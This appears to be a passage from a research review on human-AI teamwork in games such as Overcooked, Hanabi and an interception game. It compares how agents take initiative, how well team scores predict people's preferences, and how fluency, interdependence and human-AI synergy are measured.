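Handing over the lead can also make people less attentive. *Collabor-Action!* (Bezerra, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people were more aware of the situation when a robot deliberately acted less autonomous than it was. This is a reason for a capable machine to involve its partner occasionally even when it doesn't need help, at least in dangerous work such as space exploration.

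An agent's level of initiative doesn't have to be fixed. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a shared-workspace task to compare fixed levels of autonomy with autonomy that changes with the situation. They cite earlier findings that more autonomy does not always improve a team's performance.

### An agent that steers its team

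In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, a training method called Influence-Based Team Steering rewards the agent for moving the whole team towards a better way of playing, which goes well beyond taking initiative.

The researchers first train a pool of artificial teams. Agents in these teams earn extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful in the next few steps, such as leaving an onion within the teammate's reach. Each team $m$ then gets a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1, based on how well it plays. Next, the researchers train a network to look at recent play and estimate the probability $p_t(m)$ that it came from each team. The quality of the current play is the average of the team scores, weighted by these probabilities:

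$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

During training, the steering agent receives a bonus equal to any rise in $Q$ over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has three teams with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the current play resembles them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $Q$ is 0.36. If the probabilities then shift to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, $Q$ rises to 0.64 and the bonus is 0.28. The agent receives no penalty if $Q$ falls. When the agent plays with people, it no longer receives the bonus, but it still uses the network's analysis of recent play to choose its actions.

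Thirty people tested the agent in three layouts, 10 playing alone with it and 20 joining it in pairs. Its teams scored significantly higher than those of both rival agents in two of the six combinations of layout and team size. In the two-player Pipeline layout, where onions must pass through a long chain of steps to reach a pot, its teams averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 for the rivals' teams. In three-player Forced Coordination, they averaged 479, compared with 435 and 423.

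People generally rated the steering agent favourably compared with the other two, although they trusted AI teammates less than human ones. The steering doesn't seem to have bothered them, but nobody told them how the agents worked, and they may not have noticed it. People might feel differently about an agent that steered them visibly or kept steering after they had settled on another plan. *Beyond Partner Diversity* warns that such agents could disrupt coordination between people or favour efficient habits that not everyone wants.

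### When language models act, guide or defer

General-purpose language models aren't trained for one particular game, so it's less obvious when they will take the lead. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a maze in which a model and a person each control one character. The team wins when either character reaches the target, and only one character can move per turn. On every turn, the model can move its own character or give the person the move, with or without a recommended direction.

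The researchers varied who was closer to the target. In some mazes one character was five steps away and the other seven, and in others both were five steps away. The team had ten turns. The model had to use a description of the maze to work out who was closer. The table shows how often each model solved similar mazes alone and how often it gave the person the first move.

| Model | Solved alone | Model closer | Equal | Person closer |
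| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone nearly always made the move themselves unless the person had the shorter route. Command R often involved the person, but no more often when the person had the shorter route. Judged only by how often it involved its partner, Command R would look the most cooperative model in the equal condition, but its teams reached the target in only 22.5% of those games.

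In all 480 games, no model gave away the first move without recommending a direction, and the models almost never did so later. This was probably sensible under the rules, because the models had the whole map while the person could see only the area around their own character.

When both routes were equally fast, the stronger models almost always made the move themselves instead of directing the person to the target. These games are the most interesting for a designer who cares about preference, since an agent designed to involve the person could have let them play without slowing the team. The study doesn't show whether people would have liked this better, because four of the researchers played all the human parts, and Li and colleagues compared the models' choices and results but did not measure how much anyone enjoyed playing.

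### Work that nobody does

Deference works best when the person is able and willing to do what the agent leaves to them, and when the agent has something else useful to do. Omit usually meets both conditions, since it gives up one target and goes after another. This probably explains why yielding hurt the team so little.

However, under the rules that Mayer and colleagues describe, if the person clicks on a target too late to catch it, Omit still leaves it alone, even if Omit could have caught it. The game already calculates the person's course, so a designer could easily make the agent ignore clicks that come too late. People might still be annoyed at losing a target they believed they could reach.

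Agents can also learn to give things up for no purpose. *Beyond Partner Diversity* reports a test in which agents earned a bonus whenever one put an item down and another picked it up. In some training runs, they got stuck passing items back and forth. In a three-player kitchen, the average score was 48 with the bonus and 105 without it. The Honor of Kings agent that followed players around had a similar fault.

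An obedient agent in Overcooked can leave work undone. If a person discourages it from making deliveries and then gets busy with onions, finished soup may sit in the pot, and the person can't change the settings until the next round. The agent could serve the soup anyway, but McDonald and Gonzalez found that people were harder on a partner that strayed from settings they had chosen themselves. The agent might do better to signal that it is about to serve the soup and give the person a few seconds to object.

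## Whether team score predicts preference

An agent that serves the soup against a person's instructions would raise the team score but might annoy the person. A designer weighing these effects needs to know how much people care about the score, and the evidence looks contradictory. Researchers working with Hanabi and the interception game have reported that team score poorly predicts which AI teammate people like, but in recent studies of cooking games, people mostly like the agent they score highest with.

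### Rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi

Doubts that team score predicts preference go back to an experiment that Siu and colleagues published in 2021. Twenty-nine people played Hanabi with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions, and with an agent trained by Other-Play, a modified form of self-play. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. Other researchers, including Mayer and colleagues, have cited this as evidence that people prefer rule-based partners to learned ones. But an experiment with one agent of each kind can't separate the effect of learning from the agents' other differences.

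In 2025, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people. RandomBot picks legal moves at random, while SmartBot and HolmesBot follow hand-written rules. The other five learned to play, one through Other-Play, one through a related method called Any-Play, and three through off-belief learning (explained below). Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, up to $30 in total.

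After each set of games, participants rated their partner on several seven-point scales. Siu and colleagues summed six of the answers into a teamwork rating, which they describe as running from 0 to 35. The six statements cover teamwork, trust, predictability, whether the two players understood each other's intentions, and whether the team would do well in future. Participants also reported which of their two partners they preferred, but the main analysis uses the teamwork rating, which is not quite the same as preference.

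The correlation between the team's score and this rating was 0.35, so score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. People whose team scored ten points more typically rated their agent 3.7 points higher. Much of this correlation came from RandomBot, which averages 1.2 points out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself and got the lowest ratings. Without RandomBot, the correlation was 0.20, score accounted for about 4% of the variation, and ten extra points went with a rating only 2 points higher.

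Siu and colleagues then measured how each agent behaved in games with other AIs, and compared those measures with people's ratings.

| Measure | Correlation, all eight agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | Not measured | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
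| Diversity of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Diversity of action-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Link between one player's move and the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card it knows is unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

They conclude that an agent's average score with other AIs predicts its ratings better than its score with the actual person. When RandomBot is excluded, this holds only for scores with agents trained by the same method, and the difference is small (0.23 versus 0.20). Scores with unrelated agents had no clear relationship to ratings.

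The comparison is also somewhat biased against the human score. One person's score over three games depends heavily on the cards and on how well that person plays, and this noise weakens its correlation with anything else, whereas the AI-only measures are averages over hundreds of games. But each AI-only measure has only one value per agent, so even with 241 participants there are only eight distinct values to compare, or seven without RandomBot. With so few agents, any habit that the popular ones happen to share will correlate with the ratings.

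### Varied actions and off-belief learning

Action diversity is a good example of this problem. Siu and colleagues measured it with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of turns on which the agent makes move $x$, out of 20 possible moves. Entropy ranges from 0, for an agent that always makes the same move, to about 3.0, for one that makes all 20 equally often. The three off-belief agents had entropies between 2.76 and 2.82, and the other four non-random agents were between 2.56 and 2.74. People gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings, but they may have liked something about those agents other than their variety. RandomBot had the highest entropy, at 2.91, and people disliked it.

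The strongest correlate in the table measures how much one player's move reveals about the next player's. Siu and colleagues expected ratings to peak at intermediate values of this measure, because a good partner should respond to the last move but also plan over several turns. They therefore fitted a curve, and the ratings did peak there. But a curve can fit seven or eight agents more closely than a straight line can, so its correlation isn't directly comparable with the others.

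Off-belief learning is designed to prevent private conventions. A level-one agent relies on the information in the game and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. A level-two agent assumes that its partner plays like a level-one agent, and so on. The experiment included levels one, two and four.

The high ratings of these agents show that people can like a learned partner at least as much as a rule-based one, contrary to the simple reading of the 2021 experiment. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent also received comparable ratings this time, so the original preference for SmartBot didn't clearly reappear.

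People also scored higher on average with the off-belief agents than with the Other-Play and Any-Play agents, which they rated lower. Yet an individual's score was a poor predictor of that person's rating. Both results can hold because luck can outweigh the difference between two agents when one person plays only a few games, but averaging over dozens of people reduces the effect of luck.

A designer who chose agents by their scores with other AIs would have picked the wrong ones. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest average scores with unrelated partners, at 16.4 and 16.1, while the off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8. Any-Play's training even resembles the method that produced the best-liked agent in Strouse and colleagues' Overcooked experiment. The choice of test partners may explain the mismatch, because Siu and colleagues point out that an agent's average score with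 other AIs depends heavily on which AIs are in the pool.

### Moves that look like mistakes

Siu and colleagues suspected that people react badly to moves they can see are wrong. They looked at moves that are worse than some available alternative whatever the partner does, judging only one turn ahead because people can't easily look much further. One such move is discarding a card the agent knows is playable, since playing it would score a point immediately. Another is playing a card the agent knows is unplayable, which loses the team one of its three lives.

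With RandomBot excluded, teamwork ratings were 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale, for each additional percentage point of turns on which an agent discarded a playable card. That figure is an extrapolation, because none of the seven agents made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of turns, so the data support a difference of at most about 4.5 points. HolmesBot and SmartBot made the mistake most often, and their hand-written rules make them unusual in other ways too.

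When Siu and colleagues left out RandomBot and HolmesBot, agents that more often played a card known to be unplayable tended to get lower ratings. The correlation was −0.155, and each additional percentage point of these moves went with a rating about 6.5 points lower. With all eight agents included, the correlation was positive, but RandomBot and HolmesBot lose their games so early that they seldom get the chance to make such a move.

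The clearest evidence comes from a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which people could press at any time. They knew it wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, and the researchers gave no examples of what counted as questionable. When people pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the presses were for a card the agent knew was unplayable. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% were for a card the agent knew was playable. In games between AIs, each of these mistakes made up about 1% of turns or less for every agent except RandomBot, so people seem to notice them far more than their frequency would suggest.

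The other 87% of complaints about discards concerned moves that weren't mistakes by this definition. Some may have been poor moves of another kind, and others may have been good moves that the person didn't understand. Siu and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a famous Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like an error until it turned out to be decisive. A human teammate who saw such a move might lose trust long before it proved useful. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid moves that look bad, or explaining the moves in advance. Avoiding a good move would lose the team points, so explaining it seems better where the game allows it.

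Visible mistakes may also help explain why Bottom-Feeder was unpopular in the interception game when there were 15 targets. But most people still chose it over Ignorant, so they apparently minded an agent making foolish choices less than one interfering with their own choices.

### Cooking games in which the top scorer is the favourite

The clearest agreement between score and preference comes from *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Its 66 participants played Burrito, a game similar to Overcooked but more complicated, in which players chop, grill and assemble ingredients and can put out kitchen fires. They could see only a small area around their character. Each person played one two-minute round with the new agent, PIP, and one with each of two older agents, GAMMA and GOAT. GAMMA had trained with artificial partners produced by a generative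 model, and GOAT with the generated partners that were hardest to work with.

PIP scored much higher than the other agents and was most people's first choice. Participants also rated it higher in all six questionnaire categories. For overall experience, they gave PIP 5.27 out of 7, compared with 3.18 for GOAT and 3.45 for GAMMA.

The agent in *CooT* adapts its play to a partner based on their recent rounds together. Thirty-six people played eight consecutive rounds of Overcooked with it and with each of three other agents. It averaged 63.5 points and the runner-up averaged 53.0, a gap of about half a soup per round. Eighteen participants chose the *CooT* agent as the best, and eight chose the runner-up.

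In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with copies of itself and with partners that lose reward for coming near certain states of the game, so they have to find another way to do the task. With 40 human players, the agent scored highest in all five Overcooked layouts. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for how smoothly the pair worked together.

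The table adds the 73-player study in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

| Study | People | Score | Preference or rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* | 66 | 476 against 370 and 356 | 73% ranked the top scorer first |
| *CooT* | 36 | 63.5 against 53.0, 51.0 and 40.5 | 50% chose the top scorer as best |
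| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | Top scorer significantly ahead of five others | People found the top scorer more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to interfere |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Top scorer ahead in all five layouts | People rated the top scorer's coordination as the smoothest |

These studies show that one agent can have both the highest score and the best ratings, but they are weaker evidence that people like an agent because of its score. In each study, researchers compared their own new agent with older ones, and the new agent differed in much more than score. Researchers are also less likely to publish a new training method if people disliked the resulting agent. In the Burrito study, the score was on the screen during play, so a good score could have raised people's ratings of how predictable or adaptable their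 partner was.

Below first place, scores and preferences matched less closely. In Burrito, GOAT scored slightly more than GAMMA, but people rated it lower in all six categories. Their average scores differed by only 15 points, and each had a standard error of almost 20, so the two may have been equally productive.

The discrepancy in *CooT* is harder to dismiss. An agent called HSP, which had trained with partners pursuing a variety of hidden goals, averaged 40.5 points, while BC, which had learned by imitating good play, averaged 51.0. People nevertheless rated HSP higher for collaboration (2.7 against 2.0) and for adaptivity (2.2 against 1.8), and five people chose each as the best. BC's lead of half a soup per round did not make it more popular than HSP, although the scores of the favourite and the runner-up differed by the same amount.

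Researchers could test the role of score more directly with existing data from all four studies. For example, a few of the 66 Burrito players may have scored more with GOAT or GAMMA than with PIP. If people preferred the agent they scored best with, those players should have ranked the agents differently from everyone else. If nearly everyone preferred PIP regardless of their own scores, the way it played probably mattered more than the points.

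### Inconclusive score effects in the interception game

No score in Mayer and colleagues' regression had a Bayes factor above 3, so they conclude that neither the agent's performance nor the person's own drives preferences. The table shows each score's weight with its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true weight with 95% probability if the model is right.

| Score | Targets | Weight | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
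| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's | 5 | 0.26 | −0.28 to 1.08 | 1.2 |
| Agent's | 5 | 0.33 | −0.20 to 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Person's | 15 | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.51 | 1.3 |
| Agent's | 15 | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.45 | 0.8 |

All four Bayes factors are inconclusive, so they don't show that scores have no effect. The estimates are all positive, which if anything suggests that people prefer agents with higher scores.

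The intervals are also consistent with a large effect. If one unit is about one standard deviation, a person who scored one unit more with one agent could choose that agent anywhere from 43% to 75% of the time with 5 targets, and from 48% to 63% with 15. A 75% preference would be about as strong as the preference for PIP in Burrito.

Part of the uncertainty arises because the regression includes both players' scores and the gap between them, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Since the gap depends on both scores, its clear effect already shows that people's preferences were related to performance.

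The regression didn't include team score as a separate measure, and the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether team score predicts preference because all five agents were good at intercepting targets. Omit and Ignorant earned almost the same team score, so the large preference for Omit shows that how an agent plays matters when scores are close. The result leaves open whether people would still have preferred Omit if it had lowered the team's score by a third.

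### When obstruction costs points

One possible explanation for these differing results is that people strongly prefer the higher-scoring agent when the other agent does badly, especially if it gets stuck or blocks their way, but when both agents are competent, they choose based on how the agents play.

The Hanabi correlations fit this fairly well. The correlation between score and rating falls from 0.35 to 0.20 when RandomBot, a very poor partner, is excluded. The preference for Omit also fits, as do the higher ratings for the Honor of Kings agent that won slightly fewer matches. In Strouse and colleagues' experiment, two agents' teams delivered similar numbers of soups, but people preferred one of the agents.

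Obstruction can produce large score gaps in Overcooked. Kang and colleagues found that self-play agents in the Coordination Ring layout averaged 287 points with copies of themselves but 41 with agents from a different training run. When two cooks have incompatible habits in a narrow corridor, neither can get much done. A person with such a partner gets a low score and has a frustrating time, so a preference for the higher-scoring agent could come from either the score or the frustration.

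With 5 targets, the Ignorant agent got in people's way more than any other agent and still had the highest team score, which doesn't fit the explanation as it stands. This is possible because an agent that takes a person's target in the interception game still earns the points for the team, while an agent that blocks the corridor in Overcooked delays the soup. People may dislike obstruction in both games, even though it lowers the score only in Overcooked. If so, team score would predict preference in games where the behaviour that annoys people also loses the team points.

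Hanabi partly supports this version. Players can't block a corridor in Hanabi, but an AI that plays an unplayable card annoys its human teammate and loses the team a life. Many of the other moves people complained about may not have hurt the score. Score should therefore predict ratings only weakly, as Siu and colleagues found.

People rated BC a worse partner than HSP despite its higher score, perhaps because it got stuck or stood in their way more often. *CooT* reports no count of collisions or stalled time for its human games that would settle this. The results from Coins and from the Overcooked agent with adjustable settings suggest that people care about more than obstruction, since perceived warmth and a sense of control affected preferences even after researchers accounted for the score.

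The collision data from Kang and colleagues come closest to a direct test, but they count collisions per delivery, which mixes obstruction with score. Suppose two agents each bump into the person 12 times, but one team delivers three soups and the other four. The rates are then 4 and 3 collisions per delivery, so the higher-scoring agent looks less obstructive even though it was in the way just as often. Researchers could avoid this by including collisions per minute and the number of deliveries in the same regression, to see whether people with the same score still gave lower ratings to partners that bumped into them more often.

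## What preference ratings can and cannot show about the quality of collaboration

Knowing exactly how much collisions and points each affect people's ratings would explain the ratings, but it would not show how well the pair collaborated. A pair can collaborate well in some respects and badly in others. For example, a team can score well while one member does nearly everything, and a person can enjoy every round without getting any better at the game.

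The table lists the main parts of collaboration quality, a way to measure each, and how well a preference rating can substitute for that measurement.

| Part | Measure | Can a rating stand in for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team score | Points both players earn together | Only roughly, unless one agent is far worse |
| Gain over the better member | Team score minus the higher of the two solo scores | No, because people don't see the solo scores |
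| Mutual dependence | Handovers between the players that help finish the task | Probably not |
| Fluency | Idle time, overlapping activity and delays | Partly |
| Learning | Improvement in the person's solo score, compared with people who practised alone | There is no evidence that it can |
| Effort | Number of actions, or a workload questionnaire | Partly, though people enjoy some kinds of effort |
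| Willingness to continue | Share of people who choose another round with the agent | Fairly well |

### Mutual dependence

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured how much two Overcooked players rely on each other. They describe each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and by the facts it makes true. An earlier action $a_j$ by one player and a later action $a_i$ by the other form an interdependence if:

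$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

Here $\text{add}(a_j)$ is what the first action makes true and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is what the second action requires. For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter, the other can pick it up. The handover counts as constructive only if the onion eventually contributes to the team's goal and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

The researchers recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four existing types of agent. In the Counter Circuit layout, either cook can make soup alone, but passing onions across the middle counter saves a lot of walking. People started more than half of the handovers there, and the agents failed to take up 70–98% of those attempts. The correlation between a team's score and its constructive handovers was only 0.19, so teams could score well without much such cooperation.

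In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the correlation was 0.81. Biswas and colleagues conclude that score is a reliable sign of cooperation in such layouts. But the layout makes a high correlation almost inevitable, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. Teams with an agent called COLE averaged 56.9 points, which would require 11.4 handovers at the usual 20 points per soup, and they averaged 11.37. Counting handovers therefore gives almost no information beyond the score in that layout.

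In Counter Circuit, one agent ignored 98% of people's attempts to help. The same training method produced the agent that people preferred to every alternative in Strouse and colleagues' experiment. The two studies compared different sets of agents, but together they suggest that people can like an agent that rarely accepts their help.

But low dependence doesn't necessarily mean poor collaboration. In the interception game, no action creates the conditions for another, so Omit and Ignorant would both score zero on this measure, even though Omit cooperates by staying out of the way.

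### Fluency, learning and effort

Fluency is how smoothly two partners fit their actions together. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, list four timing measures from earlier work by Hoffman: how long the person is idle, how long the robot is idle, how long both are active at once, and functional delay. The last is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, as a share of the total task time $T$:

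$$\text{functional delay} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \left(\text{start}_{k+1} - \text{end}_k\right)$$

The sum covers every time the work passes from one partner to another. If this happens ten times in a 100-second task and the next partner always starts a second late, the functional delay is 10%. If the next partner always starts a second early, it is −10%.

Weiss and colleagues filmed a person and a robot sharing a task and varied the timing between videos. About 50 online viewers watched each set of three videos and rated eight statements, such as "The robot was trustworthy." Timing had no apparent effect on most ratings. The main exception was how fluently the team worked together, which viewers rated higher when the partners spent more time active at once and less time both idle (Bayes factor 18.5). Increasing the time both were active from 28% to 49% was enough to make a difference, but there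 was only very weak evidence that changing functional delay had an effect.

A rating can therefore reflect some differences in fluency and miss others. These viewers weren't doing the task, and someone who has to wait for a robot may be more sensitive to delays. Functional delay is also a better measure for turn-taking games than for the interception game, where both partners act all the time. Idle time would be more useful there, because it would include the person's waits for new targets.

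Ratings also did not fully match the differences in score in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a 2025 study with 119 participants. Its new agent scored significantly higher than both comparison agents, but people rated it significantly higher for fluency and trust than only one of them. The researchers dropped survey answers from people who failed attention checks, so they had less data on ratings than on scores and may have missed a difference in ratings.

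Learning requires a test without the agent. One measure is:

$$L = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

$A_0$ and $A_1$ are the average solo scores before and after practice for people who practised with the agent. $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the same averages for people who practised alone. If the first group improves from 40 to 52 and the second from 40 to 55, $L$ is −3, even if the first group had much more fun. The interception experiment had no solo rounds, so it can't show whether anyone learned more from Omit than from Ignorant.

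Effort is easier to record, but reducing it doesn't always improve the experience. Players of the virtual-reality puzzle enjoyed themselves less when their companion did all the work. Designers need to know which kinds of effort people would gladly give up, and a rating of the whole experience doesn't show that.

### Several explanations for one choice

Researchers can easily misjudge why people like an agent, even when ratings accurately reflect that they do. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people generally favoured simpler agents when targets were scarce and more complex ones when targets were plentiful. They count Omit and Bottom-Feeder as simple and Divide as complex. But Divide also behaves differently from the others, and Delay, which adds a rule to Omit, wasn't especially popular at either limit. Participants couldn't see the agents' code, so they more likely responded to Divide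 staying on its own side of the arena. To test the effect of complexity, researchers would need simple and complex programs that produce the same visible behaviour.

One event can also change several measures at once. Suppose an agent that is already ahead takes a 10-point target the person was about to reach. The person's score is 10 points lower than it would have been, the agent's is 10 higher, the gap between them is 20 wider, and the agent has one more steal. The team score is the same. If most of the differences between rounds come from events like this, it is hard to tell from a regression which change people minded.

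This overlap probably helps explain why the weights on individual scores were so uncertain, especially with 5 targets. More participants would help, but varying each measure separately would be better. For instance, an agent could take a person's target but give that person the points. If people still disliked the agent, they would be objecting to the interference, not to losing points.

Players who see two individual scores side by side may treat the interception game as partly a contest, even though the stated goal is a high team score. A preference for equal scores may therefore not carry over to Overcooked, where the only score is shared, even if people's attitudes towards AI teammates are the same in both games.

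### Ratings and choices that express one impression

Ratings predicted choices in the interception game with 84% accuracy at 5 targets and 81% at 15, but this doesn't show that the rated qualities caused the choices. A person may form one overall impression of an agent and base both the ratings and the choice on it. If ratings and choices each correlate at 0.9 with that impression and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Asking for the choice first, as Mayer and colleagues did in part of their second experiment, doesn't solve this, because both answers could still come from the same impression.

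The published percentages give a rough idea of how much the ratings add. If participants were spread evenly over the ten pairs, a rule that always predicts the agent most people preferred in each pair would be right about 70% of the time at 5 targets and 69% at 15. This slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because the rule is based on the same choices it predicts. No rule that makes the same prediction for everyone with the same pair could do better on these data.

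The extra 12 to 14 percentage points must therefore come from differences between people who compared the same two agents. Some had different experiences, perhaps because the agent happened to take more of their targets. Others may have had different tastes or been in a better mood. To reduce the problem, researchers could ask people to rate each agent after one round and choose between them several rounds later. They could also use one group's ratings to predict another group's choices, which would show how much of the preference depends on the agents themselves.

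### Short games and small stakes

Participants in the interception experiment made their first choice after three minutes with each agent. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the 73 participants played only 200 time steps with each agent, in a game where a soup normally takes 20 steps to cook. These first impressions matter for whether people keep using something, but they may not last. People could learn to predict an agent that seemed odd at first, or tire of one that seemed considerate. Attig and colleagues, who had people play two games of Hanabi with each partner, describe this as a limited test of how a partnership develops over time.

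The participants were also a fairly narrow group. Many studies use paid online volunteers. Biswas and colleagues studied university students, 64% of whom had no experience with Overcooked. A beginner still learning the controls may prefer a partner that keeps its distance, while an expert may want one that takes part in a faster plan.

Players of the interception game received flat pay or a bonus of only $2, so they had little to lose by choosing a pleasant agent over a productive one. Their preferences don't show that a rescue team would make the same choice.

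Hiding the agents' identities makes a comparison fairer but less realistic, because people who buy an AI system usually know what it is from the start. Siu and colleagues called the partners in their Hanabi experiment the "first bot" and "second bot", so participants couldn't choose by reputation. In Attig and colleagues' Hanabi study, 94 participants played with humans and AI agents, and learned which was which after the games but before they rated their partners. The information couldn't affect how they played, but it may have affected their ratings.

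Preferences can also depend on a game's settings. Bottom-Feeder's popularity fell so sharply between the 5-target and 15-target limits that an average over both would misrepresent each. The second interception experiment's published figures combine the two limits, so they may hide a similar reversal. Because only two limits were tested, the point at which preferences change is unknown.

### The case for asking people

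These problems limit what researchers can infer from ratings, but the ratings still carry some information. In the first Coins study, participants rated each agent after three separate rounds, and their answers were consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would give values near 0, consistency was 0.68 for warmth, 0.57 for competence and 0.56 for intelligence. For "well-intentioned" it was probably about 0.70. McKee and colleagues print 0.77, but that lies outside the confidence interval they report, 0.66 to 0.73. Each agent kept the same colour throughout the session, however, so some people may have repeated a rating they remembered.

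The identities of the two agents alone accounted for 36% of the variation in people's preferences between them in the first study and 40% in the second. They would have accounted for much less if preferences had mostly reflected people's moods.

Preferences also matter for adoption, because an agent can't improve anyone's results if they turn it off. Suppose one agent would raise a person's score by 10 points but only 40% of people keep using it, while another would raise it by 8 and 80% keep using it. The first adds an average of 4 points per person offered it and the second adds 6.4. McKee and colleagues treat the choice to play again with an agent as a stand-in for the choice to adopt an AI system, and found that this choice followed perceived warmth much as stated preferences did. But the choice in their Coins experiment was about one more round of a short game, so it provides only indirect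 evidence about what people would keep using for months.

Game scores don't measure everything that matters to people. A game log can record how often an agent took someone's coins, but not whether that person felt taunted. McKee and colleagues recommend asking about preferences, especially where the usual performance measures are poorly defined or inadequate. They also caution that preferences don't establish whether an AI system serves human values.

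### Whether the team beats its best member

When the result matters more than the experience, the useful question is often whether the team does better than either member would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy. They distinguish it from augmentation, which means that the team does better than the person alone. For each experiment, they calculated:

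$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{S}_{\text{team}} - \bar{S}_{\text{baseline}}}{SD}$$

The numerator is the difference between the team's and the baseline's average performance. $SD$ is the pooled standard deviation, and $J$ is a small correction for sample size. For augmentation, the baseline is the person alone, and for synergy, it is the better of the person and the AI.

Their 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. An updated analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract the results. Its October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all new.

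| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If performance follows a bell curve, a $g$ of −0.35 means that the average team does better than only about 36% of results from the better member alone. The estimate comes from 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight outliers, the estimate shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. Choosing the better of two measured results also raises the baseline slightly, because the higher result is partly due to luck.

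The loss isn't universal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. People and AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out, and that advantage doesn't depend on whether the doctors enjoy working with the software.

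In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both members ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
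| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it may not. Someone checking hotel reviews could be very happy with an AI that raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have no way to notice that the AI would have been 4 points more accurate without them.

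People liked having control over the Overcooked agent, and interception players liked an agent that left them something to do. If the AI is better at the task, these arrangements may give more of the work to the weaker member, and a team that people enjoy may perform worse than the AI would alone. This conflict between preference and performance is only a possibility, because the meta-analyses didn't examine whether people preferred the combinations with the largest performance losses.

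They also mostly concern AI advisers. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Division of labour, which is closer to what an AI teammate does, looks more promising. The 2026 analysis found more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and was not corrected for multiple testing. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not significant.

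### A best-member test for games

The interception experiment can't show whether its teams beat their best member, because neither people nor agents played alone. Solo rounds would be easy to add, but almost any team might beat a solo player because two players can cover more of the arena than one. A pair of agents would be a harder benchmark. Comparing the team with a single agent would show whether the person adds anything, and comparing it with two agents would show whether a second agent would add more than the person does.

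Biswas and colleagues report the Overcooked scores needed for the second comparison, although they collected them for another purpose. The table gives each agent's average team score when playing with a copy of itself and when playing with people.

| Agent | Counter Circuit, with a copy | Counter Circuit, with a person | Forced Coordination, with a copy | Forced Coordination, with a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
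| COLE | 120 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 100 | 50 | 140 | 44 |
| HSP | 120 | 41 | 100 | 61 |
| FCP | 60 | 23 | 80 | 35 |

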